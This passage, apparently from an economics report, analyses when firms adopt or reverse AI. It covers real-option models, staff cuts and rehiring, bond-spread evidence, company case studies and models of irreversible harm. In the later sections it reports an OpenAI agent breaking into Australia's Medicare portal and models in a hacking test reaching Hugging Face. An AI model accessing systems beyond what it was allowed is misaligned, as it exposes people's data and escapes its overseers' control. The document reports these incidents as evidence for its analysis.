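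The share of firms using AI can rise even while many firms stop using it. Between November 2025 and November 2026 the national rate rose by 7.7 percentage points. If a quarter of the firms using AI at the start had stopped during the year, their exit would have lowered the rate by 4.3 points, and new users would have had to add 12. The published rates would be the same if no firm had stopped and new users had added only 7.7 points. The difference matters because Dixit's model predicts that when entry and exit costs are both small, firms should start and stop often as their estimates of the technology's value change.

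Abandoned pilots are even harder to see in adoption statistics. If each pilot has a 43% chance of ending without deployment, as in Tewari's example, and the results are independent, a firm that runs one pilot has a 43% chance of dropping out of the statistics. A firm that runs five has only a 1.5% chance of abandoning all of them, and it still counts as a user if one is deployed. Large companies could therefore abandon many projects while their adoption rate kept rising.

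Most of the successful projects in Pereira and colleagues' sample followed a failed one, which is consistent with this pattern. Those firms, at least, could stop a project at a low enough cost to try again.

### When the token bill is the brake

Most firms' token bills are small, but agents that write software can use large numbers of tokens. In the programming cost estimate mentioned earlier, renting a model for a hundred developers cost about $879,000 a month.

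A firm with a bill like that could save up to $479,000 a month by capping each developer's spending at $4,000 a month, and it could raise or remove the cap the next day. In the models' terms, this is a cheap partial exit. A firm on a committed-use contract would save nothing until the contract ended, and a firm that had already let go the people who used to do the work would find it much harder to operate under a cap.

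The cap would also show that the token bill had begun to limit use. A token bill only rules out work worth less than its tokens, whereas a set-up cost makes an uncertain firm hold off even when it expects to gain. Lower token prices should therefore increase use immediately where the bill is the obstacle, but they will do little for firms that have not yet integrated a model because of the set-up cost.

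A cap on token spending is a crude tool. Developers who paid for their own tokens would stop when the next dollar of tokens was worth less than a dollar to them, but they have little reason to stop when their employer pays. A manager who cannot see what each request was worth can only limit the total, which stops heavy users even when their work is valuable and does nothing about waste by light users. A firm has less need of a cap if it can measure the value of each use, as with an invoice system that records every correct answer.

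*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a McKinsey survey, reports that organisations are coming to terms with the cost of AI as they deploy programming agents. Even so, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. This difference hints that the fixed cost of integration and supervision is a bigger obstacle than the cost of tokens, because a fixed cost weighs more on small firms, while a token bill grows with use and should affect small and large firms roughly alike. However, McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its respondents are not a random sample.

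Some firms have cut back on other software instead. In the same survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with programming agents. These firms save the price of the product, which was often a subscription they could have cancelled, but they now own software that they cannot sell if they stop needing it.

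## Replacing staff and the cost of taking it back

A firm that pays for AI by the token can stop paying at any time, but stopping will not bring back any staff it dismissed when it started using the model.

In the rented invoice example, a firm that starts at once is 1.91 better off than one that waits a year for news. Suppose that starting at once also means letting the invoice clerks go, and that the firm would have to recruit and train new ones if the news were bad. It has an even chance of paying that cost a year later, so each 1 of rehiring cost is equivalent to 0.45 today. A rehiring cost of 4.2, less than six months' rent, would cancel the advantage of starting now. Severance pay would lower the break-even rehiring cost. The firm could instead rent the system and keep the clerks for the first year, but it would then lose most of the saving, which comes from their wages.

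### Workers as a partly fixed cost

The economist Walter Oi argued in 1962 that labour is a "quasi-fixed" factor of production. A firm can stop paying a worker's wages, but it cannot recover what it spent on recruiting and training them. It therefore hires only people whose work it expects to be worth more than their wages. Once they are trained, it keeps them as long as their work covers the wage. Business has to get a good deal worse before the firm dismisses anyone, and the workers who cost most to train are the least likely to be dismissed.

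In 1990, Samuel Bentolila and Giuseppe Bertola modelled hiring and firing under uncertainty and dismissal costs to study whether job protection laws explained high unemployment in Europe. They found that dismissal costs discourage firing much more than hiring, because a firm that fires pays the cost at once, while a firm that hires pays it only later, if ever. They also found that these costs slightly raise average employment in the long run.

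Hiring and firing costs create an inaction band for jobs, much like the one for technology in Dixit's model. Suppose a job pays $50,000 a year, recruiting and training a worker costs $12,500, and dismissing one costs the same. If the value of the work has a volatility of 10%, the approximation for small sunk costs gives a band about $15,500 wide. The firm fills the job if the work is worth more than about $58,000 a year, and dismisses the worker only if it is worth less than about $42,000. If AI doubles the volatility, these limits move to about $62,000 and $38,000.

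Suppose a language model takes over part of the job, and the rest of the work is worth $50,000. The firm keeps the worker it has, but does not hire a replacement if that worker resigns. If a fifth of the people in such jobs leave each year, half the jobs will be gone in about three years without any dismissals.

Firms may also stop hiring for work that today's models cannot do. Suppose a worker would bring in $8,000 a year more than their wage for five years, but there is an even chance that a better model will make them unnecessary after the first. Recruiting and training the worker costs $12,500, and dismissing them costs another $12,500. Ignoring interest, hiring now gains the firm $5,250 on average, while waiting a year and hiring only if the worker is still needed gains $9,750. Bernanke's rule favors waiting because delay costs $8,000, while an even chance of wasting $25,000 on hiring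 and dismissal costs $12,500 on average.

### Hiring fell first

If this theory is right, firms that use AI should cut jobs mainly by leaving vacancies unfilled, and young people looking for a first job should be affected first. Figures cited in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fit this. Postings for the entry-level jobs most exposed to AI fell by 35% between 2023 and 2025. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

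Neither figure proves that firms are waiting. Models may be best at the tasks firms used to give beginners, in which case even a firm certain about the future would hire fewer beginners.

Dismissals have grown too. American employers cited AI in 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. That is about 2.7 times as many per month. The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, and are reported in *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026). The count depends on the reasons employers give, and some of these cuts have little to do with a model taking over the work. Some companies are shedding jobs to free up money for AI, according to an Associated Press article for workers whose old employers want to rehire them (Bussewitz, 2026).

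*Too fast to adjust* (2026) cites evidence from French firms that adopting AI can raise employment on average, depending on how a firm uses the technology. Most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on employment. So far the evidence fits the theory fairly well, because a fall in hiring is easier to find than a fall in total jobs. But the rise in announced cuts suggests that more firms are now going beyond a hiring freeze.

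### An option on unknown terms

Gandhi and colleagues treat the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as the moment when firms gained an option to restructure their workforce. A firm can pay a one-off cost κ to hand work over to AI. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and then saves δwλ a year, where λ is the share of staff whose work is exposed to AI, w is their wage and δ is the gain per unit of their labour. With a discount rate of r, using the option at once is worth

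Φ = p × (δwλ/r) − κ

In McDonald and Siegel's model, the firm knows the cost and how the value tends to move. When ChatGPT appeared, nobody knew κ, p or δ. Gandhi and colleagues argue that this ignorance widens the range of possible outcomes for a firm, and more so the larger λ is. In their model, the volatility of the firm's value rises from σ₀ to σ₀ + λS, where S measures the uncertainty about the three numbers.

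Gandhi and colleagues looked for the effect in credit spreads. A credit spread is the extra yield investors get for holding a company's bond instead of US government debt of the same maturity, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The data run from 2021 to 2024 and cover 10,245 bonds issued by 800 American companies outside finance. Each company has a score, fixed before ChatGPT's release, for how much of its staff's work generative AI could do or assist. Gandhi and colleagues compared how spreads changed after the release at companies with high and low scores. They controlled for permanent differences between bonds, anything that affected all bonds in the same month, and changes in company characteristics such as debt and profits.

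After the release, spreads were between 6.2 and 7.9 basis points wider for each standard deviation of exposure. The headline figure of nearly 8 is the top of this range. The estimate that removes monthly movements common to all bonds is 6.2, or about 4% of the average spread. When Gandhi and colleagues randomly shuffled the exposure scores among the companies 1,000 times, no shuffled estimate was as large as the real one. Spreads in general fell over the period, from about 162 basis points to 135, so the finding is that exposed companies' borrowing costs rose relative to those of other companies.

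Shares in the same exposed companies outperformed others by about 0.55 percentage points a month for each standard deviation of exposure. The two results are compatible because shareholders and bondholders have different claims on a company. Suppose a company is worth 120 and owes its bondholders 100. Restructuring around AI will make it worth either 170 or 80, with equal probability.

| | Company's value | Bondholders' share | Shareholders' share |
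|---|---|---|---|
| Before restructuring | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Restructuring succeeds | 170 | 100 | 70 |
| Restructuring fails | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Average after restructuring | 125 | 90 | 35 |

The company is worth more on average, but the bondholders lose 10, because they bear part of the loss if it fails and get nothing extra if it succeeds.

Several other results support this explanation. After the release, option prices implied that exposed companies' shares would be more volatile, and analysts disagreed more about those companies' earnings. The effect on spreads was about 13 basis points for companies with below-median credit ratings and indistinguishable from zero for the rest, as one would expect if default risk caused it. The cost of insuring against default over one and three years also rose significantly, but the rise over five years or more was not statistically significant. When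 Gandhi and colleagues compared companies within the same industry, the effect on spreads was still about 7 basis points.

None of this shows that companies used the option or that the uncertainty concerned their staff. The exposure score measures what AI could do in each job, not what a company did. Gandhi and colleagues reject the rival explanation that AI made exposed companies vulnerable to competitors, arguing that their share prices would then have fallen. But if AI were about to create a few big winners and many losers in an industry, average share prices and default risk could rise together without any company replacing its staff. Their own model treats AI's effect on competition as one of the unknowns, so the bond data cannot separate the two explanations.

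They also set S at 12% to make the model reproduce the 8 basis points, so the close fit is not independent evidence for it. They put the additional interest at $1.39 billion a year, but the sample contains only fixed-rate bonds, and a company pays a higher rate only when it issues new ones.

The study suggests that investors saw AI as a large gamble for companies with many exposed jobs, but it does not test whether those companies waited. The earlier finding that capital spending grew faster at firms whose shares moved with AI does not settle this either, because that spending was mostly on equipment.

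### Lower pay before any automation

The option to replace workers may lower their wages even if no firm ever uses it. Suppose a worker produces $60,000 a year for a firm and could earn $40,000 elsewhere. If they split the $20,000 difference evenly, the wage is $50,000. Now suppose the firm could automate the job if pay talks failed, with an equal chance of gaining or losing $10,000 a year. The average gain from automating would be zero, but the firm would learn the result before committing and go ahead only if it were a gain, so the fallback is worth $5,000 a year on average. That leaves $15,000 to split, and the wage falls to $47,500, even though the worker produces as much as before and the firm has not automated the job.

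Reyes (2026), in *Uncertainty*, found that American wages moved in ways that fit this idea, which economists call the automation threat. Reyes built a monthly index from the share of articles in leading American and European newspapers that discussed AI, the economy and uncertainty together. To separate uncertainty from optimism, Reyes removed the part of the index that moved with general news about AI and the economy, then kept the rest only for months with a datable event, such as a model release or a new regulation.

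After an unexpected one-standard-deviation rise in AI uncertainty, average hourly earnings fell by about 0.1% and stayed lower. Hours worked fell by nearly 0.2% and recovered after about ten months, while employment hardly changed. For a worker on $50,000, the fall in hourly pay from a single shock amounts to only about $50 a year. Over two years, though, these shocks accounted for about 22% of the unpredicted movement in wages, compared with 2% for employment.

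Reyes uses Oi's theory to explain the fall in hours. A firm that has paid to train its workers would rather shorten their week temporarily than lose them. Shorter hours are also the easiest cut to reverse. Reyes argues that the fall in wages differs from the usual effect of an option to wait, because it comes from bargaining and does not require firms to postpone anything.

The evidence for the bargaining explanation is indirect, because Reyes observes wages, not negotiations. Average pay can also change when the mix of employed people changes. In finance, wages rose after a shock while employment fell, perhaps because firms lost their lower-paid staff first. The estimates use narrow 68% confidence bands, and the data end in April 2025, before most firms had made much use of AI. If the effect is real, it partly offsets the incentive to automate, because a worker who has accepted lower pay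 is cheaper to keep.

### Firms that changed their minds

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts early enough to keep the cost low. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot was handling calls. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were increasing at the time, and the bank was offering staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank withdrew the cuts about a month after announcing them.

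The bank told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and apologised. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment. Since they still worked there, the bank had little to undo beyond the overtime, the dispute and damaged relations with staff. It published no figure for any of these.

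Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began with a hiring freeze, as the theory predicts. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* reports that Klarna stopped hiring anyone except engineers in December 2023. Its chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, came to handle two-thirds of customer service requests, and Klarna expected it to add $40 million to profits in 2024. The Independent's *Klarna’s AI replaced 700 workers* treats 700 as the number of people who lost their work, but it was an estimate of how many full-time agents it would take to do what the chatbot did. Klarna was also using a few thousand agents from outside suppliers.

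In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality". The reversal was small at first. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that two freelance agents had started work, and that Klarna was still not replacing other employees who left. At the end of 2025, Klarna reported 49% fewer employees than three years earlier and 104% more revenue. Freelancers who choose their own hours cost less to take on and let go than employees do, so it will be cheaper for Klarna to reverse this decision than the last one.

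Ford's reversal was larger. Cabili (2026) reports in *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality control fails* (Yahoo Finance) that the carmaker spent three years hiring 350 experienced engineers because its automated quality checks were not good enough. The engineers rebuilt the AI tools to catch defects before parts reached the assembly line, and trained junior staff. In 2026 Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, put the savings from lower warranty and recall costs at hundreds of millions of dollars.

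That sum roughly indicates what poor quality had been costing, although Ford probably made other improvements at the same time. Accounts differ on whether the company had replaced these engineers with AI. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, writes that Ford let its veteran engineers go, and that some of the 350 were former employees. Cabili writes only that many of the most experienced had left before Ford could use their knowledge. In either case, Ford had to look for expertise it had lost.

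### How common reversals are

In the first of two surveys that Hong reports, the recruitment company Robert Half surveyed American hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI, and 32% said they had later reinstated the same or similar roles. Their reasons included the need for knowledge of the organisation (40%) and for more human checking than expected (38%). But 39% cited higher demand, which can make a firm hire again even if the AI works well.

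In the second, SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees, found that 19.1% of American workers said an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes the sample as an online panel that included 1,029 employed Americans. In the whole American workforce, 19.1% would be about 30 million people, but employers cited AI in only about 176,000 announced job cuts between January 2025 and October 2026. Announcements miss many small and quiet cuts, but they are unlikely to miss more than 99% of all cuts, as the SHL figure would require, so it is not credible as a measure of how often this happens. Both companies also benefit when employers worry about losing the wrong people.

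In SHL's survey, 51% of the workers who had been asked to return wanted a substantial pay rise, and 42% wanted written guarantees of job security. A 10% rise for the worker on $50,000 would add $5,000 a year for as long as the worker stays. After two and a half years, the total would pass the $12,500 it would cost to recruit and train someone new. A guarantee costs nothing at first, but it makes dismissing the worker later more expensive, so the firm has less freedom to replace the worker when a better model appears.

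Employers may reverse their cuts more cheaply by hiring different people. Stan (2026) reports in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* that the research company Forrester found 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expected them to reverse half of these layoffs quietly, by hiring abroad or at lower wages. Most of the loss from the mistake may then fall on the people dismissed rather than on the firm.

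### What a firm cannot buy back quickly

Recruiting costs understate what a firm loses if the people who left knew things that nobody had written down. Bussewitz quotes management experts who say that procedures for work such as bookkeeping are often poorly documented, and that employees do a lot of "invisible work" outside their job descriptions. A firm that compares a model with the job description will therefore underestimate the loss, and may find out only when the work stops. This problem is harder than most to discover by waiting, because a pilot may not reveal it while experienced staff are still there to fill the gaps.

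AI systems can also depend on the people they replace. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than twenty companies' early use of generative AI. Some companies used it to predict, from their experts' past work, what those experts in different departments would say about a product or document. Such a system will go out of date if the experts leave and nobody produces anything new. They also found that the most mature projects often needed support and feedback from people who knew the work well.

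Firms that keep their staff can still lose skills. Across the companies in the study, workers moved from doing tasks to supervising them. A 2025 study led by Krzysztof Budzyń offers some evidence of what may follow. It examined experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If the doctors' skill did fade, a hospital that stopped using the AI would not get back the service it had before, even with the same doctors.

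A hiring freeze leaves a gap in the supply of experienced staff, even though it looks like the easiest cut to reverse because the firm pays no severance and can start hiring again at any time. If graduates need five years to learn enough to check a model's work, a firm that hires none from 2025 to 2027 will have no newly experienced staff of its own from 2030 to 2032, however much it is willing to spend by then. It can hire them from other firms, unless those firms stopped hiring graduates too.

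Each firm therefore has an incentive to let others do the training, though some still see a reason to do it themselves. Illingworth reports that IBM, where an AI agent answers 94% of staff's personnel queries, is tripling its graduate hiring.

### If better models arrive first

A firm that cuts staff too early may never need them back, because a later model may do the work well enough. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves a strong version of this claim. Once AI does a task more cheaply than a person, counting the risk of mistakes, it is never cheapest to give the task back to that person. The proof assumes that the person's costs stay the same and that moving work between people and AI costs almost nothing. The paper notes that the result can fail if people become more skilled, AI becomes riskier or new regulations arrive.

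The proof applies to firms that have compared the costs correctly. The Commonwealth Bank had not, because it misjudged how many calls its staff would have to answer. But rapid progress can also justify leaving a mistake uncorrected. Suppose a firm has replaced the worker on $50,000 with a model that leaves it $15,000 a year worse off. Hiring someone new and dismissing them when a better model arrives would cost $25,000. If the firm expects that model within 20 months, it should keep the current one until then. Customers may get worse service in the meantime.

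Competitors may make going back even less attractive. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models firms that choose between automating work and using AI to assist their staff, when switching is costly. Depending on conditions, firms automate, do nothing or return to using staff. Once one of these moves is clearly best, it remains best as long as conditions keep shifting the same way. A firm that automated along with its rivals may therefore have no reason to go back, even if it would not have automated alone.

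Klarna's smaller workforce and higher revenue fit the view that most cuts will last, and so does the finding that two-thirds of the managers Robert Half surveyed had not reinstated any roles. Some of those managers may have kept their cuts because reversing them was too expensive. At Ford, experienced engineers improved the AI tools. A firm with nobody left who can do the work will also find it hard to tell whether the next model does it well.

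## Safety margins and harm that cannot be undone

When Ford's automated checks let defects through, Ford paid for many of them in repairs and recalls, so it had a strong reason to bring in experienced engineers. A firm has much less reason to correct a mistake that hurts only other people. In earlier waves of automation, the price of machines made firms wait, which gave those people some protection.

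### Protection by accident

Suppose a system costs a firm 100, and deploying it causes an expected external harm of 40. Society, including the firm, gains only if the system is worth more than 140. The safety margin of a deployment is the amount by which its value exceeds the sum of the firm's cost and the expected external harm.

With the volatility of 20% and discount rate of 4% used earlier, a firm that has to buy the system waits until it is worth twice its cost. It deploys at 200, which leaves a safety margin of 60. The firm does not consider the harm, but the option premium that protects its own money is large enough to cover the harm as well.

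Now suppose the firm can rent the system for 4 a year, which costs the same in present value, and stop at any time. If the set-up cost is only 0.1, the adoption threshold in Dixit's model is about 110. The firm gains 10 and other people lose 40, so the safety margin is −30.

The buyer's margin was a poor safeguard, though, because it depended on how uncertain the firm was about its profits and not on how dangerous the system was. At a volatility of 10%, the buyer would deploy at 142, leaving a margin of only 2. At 40%, it would wait for 373. A firm would therefore deploy a dangerous system early if the profits from it were steady, and would wait longest to deploy a harmless one with erratic profits. Competition would also shrink the margin. In the earlier example of rival firms, five competing buyers would invest at 115, leaving a margin of −25, almost as bad as the renter's.

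Renting also leads firms to deploy harmless systems earlier. If three systems in four are harmless and the fourth causes a harm of 40, renters who deploy all four at 110 create three gains of 10 and one net loss of 30, so society breaks even. If harmful systems are rarer than one in four, society gains from earlier deployment even without safeguards.

The renter's low threshold depends on a tiny set-up cost. With a set-up cost of 5, the firm's threshold would be about 146, and society would have a net gain of 1. The earlier evidence on integration suggests that many firms face set-up costs above 5, so some of the old protection remains for a firm's first use of AI. It is weakest when a firm extends an existing system to new work.

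Waiting can also protect people by giving them time to learn about the harm. Suppose the expected harm of 40 is a one-in-four chance of a harm of 160. If people learn whether the system is harmful before the buyer deploys it at a value of 200, they can block a harmful one, and the average margin rises from 60 to 75. For a system worth 110, the same knowledge would turn an average loss of 30 into an average gain of 7.5. But a firm that is waiting for its own profits to rise has no reason to investigate the harm, so somebody else has to.

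Delay can give people time to prepare even if it brings no new information. *Too fast to adjust* compares instant adoption with gradual adoption in a model where the economy can adjust only at a limited rate. In that model, some gradual pace is better than instant adoption unless the technology's gains are large enough to outweigh the harm from sudden disruption.

### Stopping a system and undoing its effects

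In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. The Australian government learned of this only in September. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports officials' anger at the delay, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal further delays and worries in Canberra. According to a November article in Information Age, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

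The damage was apparently small, but the case shows that being able to shut down an agent may do little to help the people affected. A shutdown prevents the agent from opening more files, but it cannot make the files already read confidential again, and their owner may have to trust somebody else's account of who saw them.

| What an agent has done | What stopping it achieves | What undoing it would take |
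|---|---|---|
| Read a confidential file | It reads no more files | Impossible, though deleting copies limits the spread |
| Changed a customer's record | It changes no more records | A backup, and a log of which records changed |
| Sent a payment to the wrong account | It sends no more payments | The cooperation of the recipient or a bank |
| Given a customer wrong advice | It gives no more advice | A correction, if the customer has not yet acted |
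| Rejected a job applicant | It rejects no one else | A second review, if the job is still open |

The time a firm takes to notice a problem can matter far more than the time it takes to stop. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day and irreversibly harms one person each day. If the firm finds out after 90 days, 90 people have been harmed, and taking an hour rather than a minute to switch the system off makes almost no difference. The firm's books would not show this problem, because the firm can stop renting the system as easily as ever.

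### The value of news that arrives in time

Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper on land development introduced quasi-option value, a measure of what society loses by taking an irreversible step before learning the consequences. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) explains it with a two-period model, which also fits a deployment whose effects nobody can undo.

Suppose a deployment brings society 10 in the first period. In the second it brings either a gain of 50, with a probability of 70%, or a loss of 60. Ignoring interest, the second period is worth 17 on average, so deploying now is worth 27. A planner who expects to learn nothing before the second period would value waiting at 17 and deploy now. A planner who expects to learn by then whether the result will be a gain or a loss can wait and deploy only if it will be a gain, so waiting is worth 70% of 50, or 35. The quasi-option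 value is the difference between 35 and 17, which is 18, or 30% of the loss of 60 that waiting could avoid.

Arrow and Fisher proposed treating this amount as a tax on immediate development. A tax of 18 cuts the value of deploying now from 27 to 9, which is less than the 17 for waiting, so even a planner who ignores future news correctly chooses to wait.

The tax doesn't always stop the project. If the first period brought 30 instead of 10, deploying at once would be worth 47 and waiting would still be worth 35, so the planner should go ahead even though the effects are irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper partly to answer the economist Myrick Freeman, who had confused quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the overall advantage of waiting, which can be negative.

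They accepted another of Freeman's points, that the conclusion changes if people can learn about a project's effects or value only by starting it. An oil company has to drill to find out whether a field off the coast of California is worth exploiting, but a biologist can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting down any of it. Fisher and Hanemann thought most cases of environmental harm were like the forest. In cases like the oil field, the right amount of development would depend on how quickly people could learn from the first few wells.

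Few estimates exist of how large quasi-option value is in practice. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica which found that quasi-option value mattered considerably less than settling how much the forests were worth, including to people in other countries. Similarly, a regulator deciding about AI may gain more from estimating the harm better than from calculating the value of waiting more exactly.

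### Slower adoption if time reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the clearest case for adopting AI slowly. In its model, every sector of an economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If this "disaster" occurs, each sector using the new technology has some chance of being unable to switch back. Sectors that can't switch back keep suffering harm, which grows with the technology's capabilities.

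Let O be a sector's yearly output with the old technology and A its output with the new one. They grow at rates g_O and g_A, and r is the discount rate. The probability that a disaster will ever come is p, and λ is the chance that it comes in a given year if it is coming at all. A sector is unable to switch back with probability η, and its yearly harm after a disaster is h times A. In the paper's main example, the sector should adopt when

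A − O > pλη × [O/(r − g_O) + (h − 1)A/(r − g_A)]

The left side is the extra output from adopting this year. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and the sector cannot reverse its adoption, multiplied by what it would then lose. As years pass without a disaster, p falls and more sectors should adopt.

Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial p at 20%, λ at 5% and η at one half, and let h range from 1 to 5 across sectors. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The table shows the results of their rule for two rates of improvement in the new technology, and what firms would do if they counted only part of the harm, so that a firm in a sector with an h of 4 acted as if h were 2.

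| Year | Best for society, 2.6% a year | Firms' choice, 2.6% a year | Best for society, 3.8% a year | Firms' choice, 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |

*Share of sectors using the new technology if no disaster has occurred.*

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates, taking a little over 40 years when progress is slower and almost 60 when it is faster. Faster progress calls for slower adoption in the long run because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, while a short delay loses little when most of the benefits are far in the future. This result holds only where the harm would exceed the technology's output. Where the harm is smaller, faster progress justifies more adoption.

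Usage pricing enters this model through η, the chance that a sector cannot switch back. If usage pricing cut η from a half to a quarter, the share of sectors that should have adopted by year 30 would rise from 29% to 73% in the slower case. If a sector could always switch back, it should adopt as soon as the new technology produced more than the old one. On these assumptions, firms that rent AI would be right to adopt it quickly.

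But the model assumes that harm ends when a sector switches back, and the harm from a leaked file or a wrongful rejection does not. Being able to cancel a contract also doesn't guarantee being able to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman mention that the use of language models in secondary schools may be impossible to reverse even after it has clearly harmed learning. A school can cancel its subscription, but its pupils can still use a language model at home.

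### Faster adoption if use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harm is discovered only through use. In the first of two periods, a planner chooses the share of the economy, x, that adopts AI. If AI is harmful, the planner discovers this with probability x before choosing again.

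Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period, and damage of 40 per period if AI is harmful. The planner puts the chance of harm at 28% and values 1 next period at 0.9 today. The expected damage is 11.2 per period, so the planner would never adopt without the prospect of learning. If adoption is reversible, the planner should still adopt everywhere at once. The first period loses 1.2 on average, but the planner learns whether AI is harmful. There is a 72% chance that it is not, and then the planner keeps the benefit of 10 in the second period. That prospect is worth 6.5 today, so adopting gains 5.3 overall.

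If adoption is irreversible, using AI more widely reveals more but also commits the planner to more damage. Let b be the benefit, d the damage, q the chance of harm and δ today's value of 1 next period. Gans's assumptions then imply that the best first-period share, when some but not all of the economy should adopt, is

x = ½ + (b − qd) / (2δq(d − b))

With a 28% chance of harm, this comes to 42%. A planner who puts the chance at 20% would adopt everywhere if there were nothing to learn, but should adopt only 69% under irreversibility. The table also includes the case where the planner learns only from the passage of time, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, with a 50% chance of detecting the harm by the second period.

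| How the planner learns | Can adoption be reversed? | First-period adoption if the chance of harm is 20% | First-period adoption if the chance of harm is 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Either | 100% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 69% | 42% |
| Through time | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Through time | No | 0% | 0% |

Both papers therefore imply that an optimist facing an irreversible choice should slow down. Their conclusions differ most for a pessimist who can reverse the choice. That pessimist should adopt the technology everywhere if using it reveals the harm, but nowhere if the harm becomes known simply as time passes.

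Both kinds of learning apply to AI. Gans suggests that laboratory tests work where conditions outside resemble those inside, as with many physical products. They work less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology, such as when pupils lose motivation because AI has made their work hard to assess. Tests of AI agents also do not always stay inside the laboratory. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, describes an OpenAI test of hacking ability in which the models accessed Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work.

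Learning through use also requires somebody to report the harm. When adoption is reversible and the chance of harm is 28%, the planner should adopt only if it has at least a 30% chance of hearing about the harm that use uncovers. Otherwise too many harmful systems stay in use in the second period. In the Medicare case, the government heard nothing for about three months, and a regulator cannot learn from damage it has not heard about. A disclosure rule could therefore make faster adoption safer.

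Gans's case for full adoption also assumes that the planner must adopt widely to learn. If the first few hundred cases reveal most of what there is to know, a small trial is enough, just as a few exploratory wells may be sufficient to assess an oil field.

### Rules that are hard to take back

A regulation can impose sunk costs too. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998; journal version 2000) examines a rule that would end the emission of a pollutant. Society cannot recover what it spent on complying if the rule turns out to be unnecessary, which is a reason to delay, but it also cannot undo the damage if the pollutant lingers, which is a reason to act early.

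In Pindyck's example, firms emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2% of the amount already released disappears each year. A rule ending these emissions would cost $2 billion, all of it sunk. Each ton does $20 of damage a year for as long as it remains, and that figure has a volatility of 20%. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government would introduce the rule once the yearly damage per ton passed $16. Allowing for the option to wait doubles this threshold to $32, as it does for a firm buying a machine, so at $20 the government should wait.

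If the pollutant never disappeared, the trigger would fall to about $21, because the damage from each year's delay would last forever. Greater uncertainty would still raise the trigger. Pindyck explains that adopting the rule commits society to its full cost, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution.

This appears to contradict Arrow and Fisher, for whom uncertainty is a reason to hold back from doing damage. The cases differ because an undeveloped forest stays intact while society waits, whereas a factory goes on polluting. Similarly, waiting for information before a firm deploys an AI system prevents harm, but if a regulator waits once thousands of firms use the system, the harm continues.

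*A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, a later note, shows that Pindyck's solution is wrong when damage rises with the square of the amount of pollutant, but confirms the simpler case used here. Pindyck also acknowledged that treating all of a rule's costs as sunk may be extreme. If society could recover them by repealing the rule, the trigger would be $16. Regulators who are unsure about AI therefore have less reason to delay a temporary limit than to delay a rule that makes firms rebuild their systems.

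### Releasing a system in stages

Suppose a firm plans to use a system on 10,000 customers, and it does irreversible harm to one in 200. A full release would harm about 50 people. If the firm starts with 600 customers, the system will harm three on average, and there is a 95% chance that at least one case appears. However, the other 9,400 customers must wait for whatever benefits the system brings.

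Staged release is much less useful against rare harm. If the system harmed one customer in 10,000, there would be only about a 6% chance that the first 600 cases included anyone it harmed. The firm must also look for harm, and if it designs the pilot to show whether the system saves money, it may never record what happened to the customers.

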